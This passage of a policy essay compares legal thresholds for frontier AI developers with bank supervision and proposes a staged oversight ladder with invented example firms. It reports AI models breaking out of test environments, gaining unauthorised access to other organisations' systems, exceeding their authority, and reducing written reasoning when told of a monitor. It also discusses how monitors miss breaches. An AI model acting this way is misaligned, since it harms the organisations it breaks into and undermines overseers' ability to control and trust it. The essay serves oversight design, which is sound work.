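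California's SB 53, a frontier-model safety law, focuses on the first two dangers. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" covers a single incident in which a model contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control. A long breakdown at a developer that hospitals depend on would not count. The law also has no higher grade, so it puts an incident that could kill 60 people in the same class as one that could kill 60,000.

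### The lines in law

The laws in force or on the way all start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common way to estimate it is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of pieces of text it learns from, then by six. A model with 200 billion values and 10 trillion pieces of text would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations (12 followed by 24 zeros), which is just over the European Union's threshold and about an eighth of the American one.

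| Law | Models covered | Companies with the heaviest duties | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or chosen individually by the European Commission | Providers of these models, whatever their revenue | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | In force from 1 January 2026 |
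| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | In force from 1 January 2027; yearly audits from 1 January 2028 |

The American laws share most of their wording. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish how they manage catastrophic risk and send the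 state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

New York first defined a large developer by its spending on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state later replaced this with California's revenue test. The governor signed the change on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will share the cost.

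Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and went further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audit requirement as the main difference from the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version one chamber sent to the other, requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of its compliance. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, whereas the PRA can appoint a skilled person itself.

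### A number followed by a judgement

The EU's method is the closest to the PRA's, which starts with a score and lets supervisors change the result. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The law then treats it as a model with "systemic risk", which brings extra duties.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the argument must be based on what the model can do. The classification stands if the Commission is not persuaded.

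The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists the kinds of evidence the Commission should weigh, including the number of users, the quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This resembles the review that moved Birchley, the invented bank with the hidden payments business, up a category.

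The EU, however, has a single threshold, while the PRA has had four categories since 2023, and the EU classifies models rather than firms. The EU also publishes its threshold and a list of the models above it, while the PRA publishes neither the weights it uses nor banks' categories. A developer can therefore plan a training run to finish just below the threshold. The Commission's power to designate models discourages this only if the Commission is willing to use it.

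### Compute as a measure of impact

The strongest argument for sorting developers by compute is that a regulator can learn about it early. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can track the resources going into a large training run and use "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its inputs, to predict roughly how capable the model will be. They can then prepare before the model exists and focus on the large companies that can best afford to comply. But Caputo sees growing evidence that developers are moving away from the ever-larger initial training runs that made these predictions possible.

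OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after GPT-4.5, but used less compute for its final training run. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, a September 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, in which a developer refines a model already trained on a vast amount of text. Earlier GPT models had each been about 100 times larger than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and continuing that trend would have taken about 10^27 operations.

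A score based on the final run would therefore have fallen as OpenAI's models improved. This matters less for a law with a single threshold, because ranking two models in the wrong order does no harm if both are on the same side of it. On a scale with several grades, the same error could put the more capable model in the lower grade.

Counting all of the company's compute would probably have given the right order. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, so the reversal may have been temporary.

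Developers can also make a model more capable by giving it more computing power to answer each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think it almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations.

There is even disagreement about how to count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include failed runs, or the compute it used to generate artificial training data, and warn that states might answer differently. The EU and the American states already use different wording. The EU's Recital 111 explicitly includes generating artificial data, while the state definitions mention only the original training run and later changes to the model.

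Fixed compute thresholds also go out of date, because cheaper hardware pushes more ordinary models over them while better methods make the models below them more dangerous. If the compute in a typical training run triples every year, a developer that now uses a tenth of the American threshold will reach it in about two years. Raising the threshold would exclude that developer again, but it would also exclude more of the small, efficient models. The Commission can change its threshold and add other measures, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions each year from 2027.

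### Grading the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who wrote before Ball joined the White House's science office, would base regulation on the company. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten US firms at the frontier.

Their best argument for assessing developers rather than individual models is that some dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own one model that can act on its own but has no knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker one that has the knowledge but cannot act on its own. Regulators who examined each model separately could miss the danger of combining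 them.

Some writers compare AI developers with banks. A bank's mistakes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) grades whole banks for much the same reason.

One objection to a spending test is that it misses small companies. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan see excluding small companies as an advantage because it protects start-ups and saves scarce regulatory expertise for the firms that need it most. Whether they are right depends largely on how cheaply a small company can produce a dangerous model.

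The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, instead wants Congress to have a federal body write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This would be closer to what an impact category should measure. But Ball and Ramakrishnan had already raised a serious problem with such triggers. If finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for it. Independent testing would reduce that problem, but the testers would need access to models that nobody has yet classified.

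Another proposal, discussed by Lawfare, is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets binding rules under government supervision. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would stifle developers. The body would still need to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

The two approaches can also work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a model could trigger duties that apply to the whole company. The state laws already do some of this, since one large training run brings a developer under the laws and meeting the revenue test adds duties on its security and internal management. Revenue is easier to check than research spending, which a company might be able to relabel as ordinary product development. But a developer can build a dangerous model before it has any revenue.

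### Calloway, Dunmere and Elmstead

Three invented developers show how much the sorting depends on the measure chosen. Calloway is a large laboratory that sells access to its models. Dunmere is a small company whose cheap model is almost as capable. Elmstead publishes its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anybody can download and run it without Elmstead's help.

| | Calloway | Dunmere | Elmstead |
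|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (operations) | 4 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Revenue last year | $12 billion | $300 million | $40 million |
| AI research spending last year | $9 billion | $150 million | $200 million |

Calloway is over every threshold. Elmstead is over the EU's compute threshold but below the one in the American state laws, and Dunmere is below both. The Commission could still designate Dunmere's model, but the state laws' compute definition would not cover a small model even if it were unusually capable. Neither Dunmere nor Elmstead would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test.

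The way regulators count compute could also change Dunmere's position. If it used another 5 × 10^24 operations to generate artificial training data, and its original figure did not include them, its total under the EU's approach would be 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to covering Dunmere. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version covered some smaller models that had learned from a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. If Dunmere had trained its model this way with $8 million of compute, the model would have qualified, but Dunmere would not have been a "large developer" because it had not spent $100 million on compute.

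Suppose a regulator copies the PRA's method and starts with a score that combines four measures. It rates each developer from 0 to 100 on each measure, with higher numbers for greater potential harm. The weights and scores in this example are invented.

| Measure | Weight | Calloway | Dunmere | Elmstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause serious harm | 40% | 85 | 80 | 65 |
| Number of users | 20% | 95 | 15 | 70 |
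| Customers' dependence on the model | 15% | 80 | 10 | 40 |
| Difficulty of withdrawing the model | 25% | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| **Weighted total** | | **70** | **41.5** | **71** |

The three methods put the developers in three different orders.

| Position | By compute | By revenue | By mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Calloway | Calloway | Elmstead |
| Second | Elmstead | Dunmere | Calloway |
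| Third | Dunmere | Elmstead | Dunmere |

Elmstead earns little because it gives its model away, but it comes first on the mixed score because it cannot take the model back. Its lead over Calloway means very little, because Calloway would lead by 73.75 to 69.5 if the regulator moved five percentage points of weight from the difficulty of withdrawal to the number of users. Their categories are more stable than their order. Under the boundaries from the Ashdale and Birchley example, both would be in Category 1 and Dunmere in Category 2 with either set of weights.

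Reviewers should question Dunmere's result. Its model is nearly as capable of serious harm as Calloway's, but its small number of users lowers its average score. However careful most customers are, one could still use the model to attack a power grid. The reviewers could therefore move Dunmere to Category 1. Unlike at Birchley, the regulator already has the figure it needs, but averaging obscures it. A better method would score misuse and dependence separately and use the higher score to decide the category.

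Elmstead's category would depend mainly on whether people could use other models in place of its own. If five equally capable models are already free to download, Elmstead's adds little danger, and the reviewers might reasonably lower its category. But if they do the same for every publisher, no publisher's category will reflect the danger of all the models combined. The PRA has the same difficulty grading small lenders.

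The regulator would also have to decide how to score untested models. If it gave them low scores, Dunmere would save money and get a better grade by skipping the tests. A high provisional score would encourage testing, but it would be hard on small companies with harmless models unless testing was cheap.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

The PRA grades hundreds of banks, so its supervisors can compare each one with many others. If eight AI developers were at the frontier, a four-grade scale would put an average of two in each grade. A regulator could supervise all eight closely instead. Grading would be more useful for finding a company like Dunmere among the many smaller ones, where compute and revenue are least helpful.

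There is also very little evidence for setting the weights, because AI developers have no record of catastrophic harm to compare with past bank failures. The state laws will produce some data on lesser incidents. California's first yearly summary is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. But the incident figures will be anonymous and combined, so outside researchers will not be able to check whether developers with more compute or revenue cause more harm.

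An AI developer can also be dangerous before it has any customers. Suppose a well-funded laboratory trains a model using 5 × 10^26 operations and lets only its own staff use it. The laboratory counts as a frontier developer under the state laws, because their definitions include companies that have started a large enough training run. But it has no revenue, so it is not a large frontier developer and does not have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, even though its model is only used internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would probably work better here, especially as it includes planned spending.

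The biggest difference from banking is that closing a developer doesn't withdraw an open model. When the PRA closed Wyelands, the bank could no longer take deposits or lend, but if Elmstead closed, everyone who had downloaded its model could keep using and changing it. A regulator would therefore need to grade Elmstead before it publishes a model, while it can still keep the weights private. Restricting Calloway might not contain a dangerous capability for long either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

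## Designing staged triggers for AI oversight

The PRA assesses both how much harm a bank could cause and how close it is to failing. Applying the second assessment to AI developers is harder because it is not obvious what failure would mean for them. Bankruptcy is a poor definition because a very profitable developer could lose control of a dangerous model, and one that ran out of money could hurt only its investors and customers.

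A better definition of failure is based on the developer's safeguards, the measures that stop its models from doing serious harm. These include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering user requests, testing the model in sealed environments called sandboxes, monitoring what it does, and protecting its weights from theft. A developer has failed when its safeguards no longer work, and is close to failure when there is good reason to think they soon won't. Its finances still matter a little, because a developer short of money may cut its security team.

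### Capability and the margin of safety

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly use capability as the trigger, so a developer has to strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the cybersecurity definition of "Critical", the level that requires stronger safeguards even while a model is in development. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

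Both tests measure how much damage the model could do, so the Critical level is closer to an impact category than to a stage in the Proactive Intervention Framework (PIF). A bank that moves up a category gets more supervision even though it is no less healthy. Similarly, a model that becomes Critical needs stronger protection even though nothing has gone wrong.

Capability triggers are useful because a developer should build its defences before it needs them. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, OpenAI also has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. But a capability trigger gives no new warning if a monitor breaks or an important repair runs late while the model's capabilities stay the same. The PIF is designed to detect that kind of decline in banks.

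The harm a failure would do and its likelihood are harder to judge separately for AI than for banks. Birchley, the invented bank, had a payments business that made the bank's failure more harmful but no more likely. A more capable model can do more harm and may also be better at getting past its own safeguards.

Suppose Calloway, the invented large laboratory, asks outsiders to plant 200 simulated breaches in its systems, and its monitors catch 194 of them, or 97%. Its model attempts about 10 real breaches a month, so at that rate the monitors miss about one every three months. Calloway then trains a cleverer model that attempts 30 a month, and the same monitors catch only 160 of the 200 planted breaches, or 80%. They now miss about six real breaches a month, 20 times as many as before, even though Calloway has not weakened any of its safeguards.

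A capital ratio compares a bank's capital with its risks, so a bank that doubles its lending without raising new capital halves its ratio, even if it has made no losses. An AI supervisor should likewise compare a developer's safeguards with the model they have to contain. A new model can then change the developer's stage only if the safeguards have not kept up with it.

### Signs of failing safeguards

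Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed several problems in 2026 that a supervisor could have used to assign it a stage. On 30 July it reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment this severe.

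The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a different gap, which lasted eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in an August report, in which it also raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

Less dramatic weaknesses can be just as informative. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, by the spring, its staff were producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. A bank supervisor would recognise this as fast growth with weak controls, which is enough for Stage 2 even if the bank has made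 no losses.

None of these facts would have changed the model's capability level, and they are easier for an outsider to understand than a forecast of what a future model might do. But Anthropic looked for problems and published them, so these facts do not show that it was in worse condition than developers that disclosed less.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies also stopped or delayed work several times during the year.

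| Time in 2026 | Main reason | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI models hacked another company, and Astra showed signs of Critical ability | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
| July and August | Claude models gained access to real systems | Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training |
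| September | Astra met the Critical definition | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, judged them sufficient and went ahead with the release |
| September | A research model gained unauthorised internet access | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in tests | OpenAI shelved the release planned for October |
| November | No incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

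Failed safeguards or bad behaviour played a part in four of the six decisions. The Critical definition was the main reason for only one, which ended with a release under stricter conditions. The companies may have made other, unannounced decisions, but in these cases they seem to have responded to evidence that failure was near, even though OpenAI's framework is built around capability.

OpenAI came close to accepting this point. Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for slowing down and calls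 for an approach that goes beyond the existing framework.

Under the new approach, if monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the September incident, the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The 30-minute rule covers only the most serious alerts, and it isn't clear whether this was one. A supervisor would want to know, because it is much easier to show that a company missed a deadline than to support a judgement about its culture.

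OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a company acting on something like a PIF stage. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and describing its own work accurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The problem was that OpenAI could not rely on the model to behave, however capable it was.

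Anthropic's record shows how much a pause in AI development depends on the company's own choice. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The equivalent for a bank would be a minimum capital requirement that lapsed whenever a rival caught up. Yet Anthropic paused some of its work that summer, and in November it delayed its next model. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes the chief executive as saying that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

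Anthropic had also thought about how to end an emergency. When it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, it set "strict exit criteria" that each team had to meet before returning to its old job, and most teams had met them by early summer. The PRA publishes nothing as definite about how a bank moves back from Stage 3 to Stage 2.

### Who could overrule the companies

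OpenAI and Anthropic describe all these decisions as their own. OpenAI decided that its models needed a pause, wrote the conditions for resuming and judged that it had met them. It may have been right each time, but a bank that wanted its restrictions lifted would have to convince its supervisors, and OpenAI had no equivalent supervisor to convince.

Two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, checked some of the work in a pilot review and found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

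ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, source code, monitoring systems and staff. METR is to assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which could produce the kind of figures a supervisor would need. As far as is publicly known, however, these evaluators can publish what they find but cannot stop a run.

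OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed it but argued that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

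The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Calloway, with revenue of $12 billion, the maximum would be $360 million. These powers suit decisions about release better than decisions about training, because a developer cannot recall a model it has never offered to anyone.

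American authorities mostly act after the event. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the state wins, the case may deter other developers, but it could not have stopped a training run in July.

Amodei wants Congress to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test advanced models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards.

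OpenAI published its own proposal within hours. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed an agreed capability limit, but OpenAI left open who would enforce this (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements in reasoning. The test for crossing the first limit is more promising because it would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

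### A ladder for Calloway

Peter Wills and others have proposed supervising frontier AI developers much as regulators supervise financial firms. The ladder below is an invented example of how that might work, with five stages like the PIF's. It assumes a regulator with powers that no authority now has in full.

| Stage | Evidence | Required action | Who decides | Way back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
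| 1 | Safeguards pass outside tests | Regular testing and a rehearsed plan for stopping each model | Supervisors | Not needed |
| 2 | A control is weak, or a new model has outgrown it | Repair by a fixed date, with limits on the new model until then | Supervisors | Outsiders confirm the repair |
| 3 | The developer misses the date, or its monitors miss a serious incident | No larger training runs, no new releases, and less independent work by models | A panel from outside the supervisory team | Repair confirmed, then three months without a repeat |
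| 4 | The developer cannot show that it can contain or stop its model | Training and tool use stop, and customers prepare to switch | The regulator's board, or two senior officials in an emergency | The board accepts new evidence that the model is under control |
| 5 | The safeguards have failed and the developer cannot or will not restore them | The model is shut down and its weights go to a custodian | A separate authority | A new application to operate |

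Calloway starts at Stage 1. When its new model appears and its monitors catch only 80% of the planted breaches, supervisors move it to Stage 2. They give Calloway 60 days to get back to 97%, and it must keep the model in sealed tests until then.

On day 60 the monitors catch 90%, so they would still miss about three real breaches a month. Calloway's directors ask for another month, which is reasonable because the team has made good progress and a rushed repair might be worse. Ashdale's directors had a reasonable argument too. The panel moves Calloway to Stage 3, which gives the engineers the extra month but stops the company from training anything larger in the meantime.

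The freeze also gives Calloway a reason to finish the repair quickly. It earns about $1 billion a month, and if its next model would add 10% to that, each month of delay costs it $100 million in sales. Spending $20 million to finish the repair a month early would then be worthwhile. Without a freeze, the engineers doing the repair would probably be working on the next model.

Three weeks later, another company finds Calloway's model inside its network, where it has been for 11 days. Calloway's monitors detected nothing, and its staff take nine hours to shut down every copy. The regulator's board moves Calloway to Stage 4.

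Returning to a lower stage should require more than a good explanation. Suppose Calloway rebuilds its monitors and they catch all 200 planted breaches. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because monitors that miss 1.5% of breaches would still catch all 200 about one time in 20. At 30 attempts a month, those monitors would let one through roughly every two months. To rule out a miss rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the monitors would have to catch every one of about 3,000 planted breaches.

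The test also has to resemble real use. OpenAI found in one evaluation that telling a model about a monitor could make it write down much less of its reasoning, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but has not defined the limit. To serve as a trigger on the ladder, the limit would need to be a number, and outsiders would need to measure the loss in tests that give the model no sign of the monitor.

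A regulator should be careful about using incident counts to set a company's stage. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, partly because it reviewed the agents' actions broadly. If each incident raised a company's stage, developers would have a reason not to look for incidents, just as a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would discourage them from looking for those.

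How a developer finds incidents is therefore better evidence than how many it finds. A small breach need not change Calloway's stage if its monitors catch it in ten minutes, since that shows the monitors work, but the same breach should move Calloway to Stage 3 if a customer discovers it three months later. An outside team should also check a sample of the warnings that Calloway's staff dismiss, since Anthropic's experience shows that dismissals can be wrong.

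Dates matter as much as incidents when designing triggers. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers also publish broader goals, as in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. A regulator could turn proposals and goals like these into triggers by giving each one a deadline and a test carried out by someone other than the developer.

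### When harm comes without a decline

The ladder depends on a developer getting worse before it fails. SVB UK went from ordinary business to resolution within days, and the risk from an AI developer could rise faster. A training run might end on a Friday with a model that can defeat all of Calloway's safeguards, and Calloway's stage would be out of date by Monday.

The incidents of 2026 support both sides of this argument. Anthropic had some early signs. It knew in the spring that its vetting was under strain, and it suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed to the July incidents. But its release checks did not show how severe the misalignment was, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had its 30-minute rule. The incidents also fell far short of a catastrophe, and nobody knows whether a catastrophe would have the same warning signs.

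A regulator can prepare for a sudden failure by relying less on the stages. It can move a developer straight from Stage 1 to Stage 4, and give named people inside the company the authority to stop a model without asking anyone. It should also demand strong basic safeguards from every high-impact developer, even one that looks healthy. For the same reason, the PRA makes large, safe banks prepare for resolution.

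Amodei proposes slowing the whole process by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, compared with 26 under the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out on its own.

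The waiting period would give outside testers time to plant 3,000 breaches, which they could hardly do over a weekend. It would not reveal a model that hides its abilities for three months, or protect against one that is dangerous on its first day unless the developer also kept it off the internet.

### Winding down a model

No authority has a procedure for winding down an AI model like the one the Bank of England uses for failed banks. Some models could not be wound down at all, because nobody can recall an open model like Elmstead's once it is published, or a model that a thief has copied. An open model therefore has to be stopped at Stage 2 or 3 of the ladder, before publication.

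Closed models are easier to shut down, because Calloway runs its model on computers it controls, but its customers need time to replace it. Suppose 40 hospital groups use the model to schedule operations, and each needs 10 working days to move to another provider. If the regulator orders a shutdown on Thursday and nobody has prepared, hospitals will be cancelling operations the following week. If Calloway has to test the move with its customers every year and begin it at Stage 4, most of the hospitals could be ready before the model is shut down.

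That is close to what the Financial Services Compensation Scheme does when it checks a bank's depositor records early. But deposits are worth the same at any bank, while a rival model may answer the same questions differently. If every good substitute has the same flaw, there may be no safe model to move the hospitals to. The regulator might then keep a limited version of the original model running as a sort of bridge bank, without internet access and only for essential customers.

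A shutdown could also do harm if the model is defending computer networks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that advanced models currently give defenders a valuable but possibly temporary advantage over attackers. Before switching off the best defensive model, a regulator would have to be sure that the model was more dangerous than the attacks it was preventing.

### Publishing the stage

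The PRA keeps PIF stages secret mainly because bad news about a bank can help make it fail. This reason is much weaker for AI developers. If customers leave Calloway after it moves to Stage 3, its model has fewer users and less access to their systems, but Calloway's monitors work as well as before.

Publication would also let customers protect themselves, for example by withdrawing the model's access to their most sensitive data. It would make it harder for a regulator to delay acting on a problem, and would build up the kind of public record that is missing for banks.

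Investors might panic instead, which matters now that Anthropic is a listed company. Its shares rose by more than 8% on the day it announced its delay, but that is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a bad grade from a regulator, because the announcement made the company look careful and the shares had been on the market for less than two weeks. A developer that loses its investors may have to cut safety work, so publishing a bad grade could do some damage at a company with little cash.

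Details of a problem are more sensitive than the stage itself. If the regulator announced that Calloway's monitors could not detect a certain kind of activity, attackers would know what to try. The regulator could publish "Stage 3, monitoring" immediately and release the full explanation after outsiders had confirmed the repair.

### The case against a mandated slowdown

There are good reasons to be wary of a ladder like this, because it lets a regulator stop some very valuable research. New models may help cure diseases, and people harmed by a delayed cure seldom know it. A regulator is blamed for an accident but rarely for a late discovery, so it may freeze too much research for too long. Bank supervisors are tempted to restrict too little, because restricting a bank can start the crisis they fear.

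Donald Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up. Amodei also takes that danger seriously. He said American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months, so a long freeze on all American developers could use up much of that lead. He proposes combining domestic rules with stricter controls on exports of chips and equipment. That might work, but it makes domestic safety policy depend on a trade policy that the safety regulator would not control.

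The regulator could also be wrong, or become too close to the companies it supervises. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials with the power to shut down models. He also expects the large laboratories to write rules that only they can afford to follow (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). His company might benefit from lighter rules, but large laboratories are clearly trying to shape the law. When a draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October, safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

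Others believe a slowdown is too weak. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Amodei calling stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". If Casar and Sanders are right that nobody can contain such systems, a ladder would only delay the failure, because no safeguard would be good enough to return a developer to Stage 1.

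Staged triggers avoid some of the drawbacks of a general slowdown because they restrict only the developer whose safeguards are failing. If Calloway is at Stage 3 and its American rivals are at Stage 1, those rivals can carry on, and the country's lead over China need not shrink much. Careful companies might even benefit. OpenAI complained that it had paused at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories met comparable standards. If all laboratories were graded on shared stages, it would at least know.

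This advantage disappears if all the leading developers have the same weakness. They use similar training methods, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during evaluations. A regulator applying the ladder consistently might have had to freeze both at once, in effect imposing a general slowdown.
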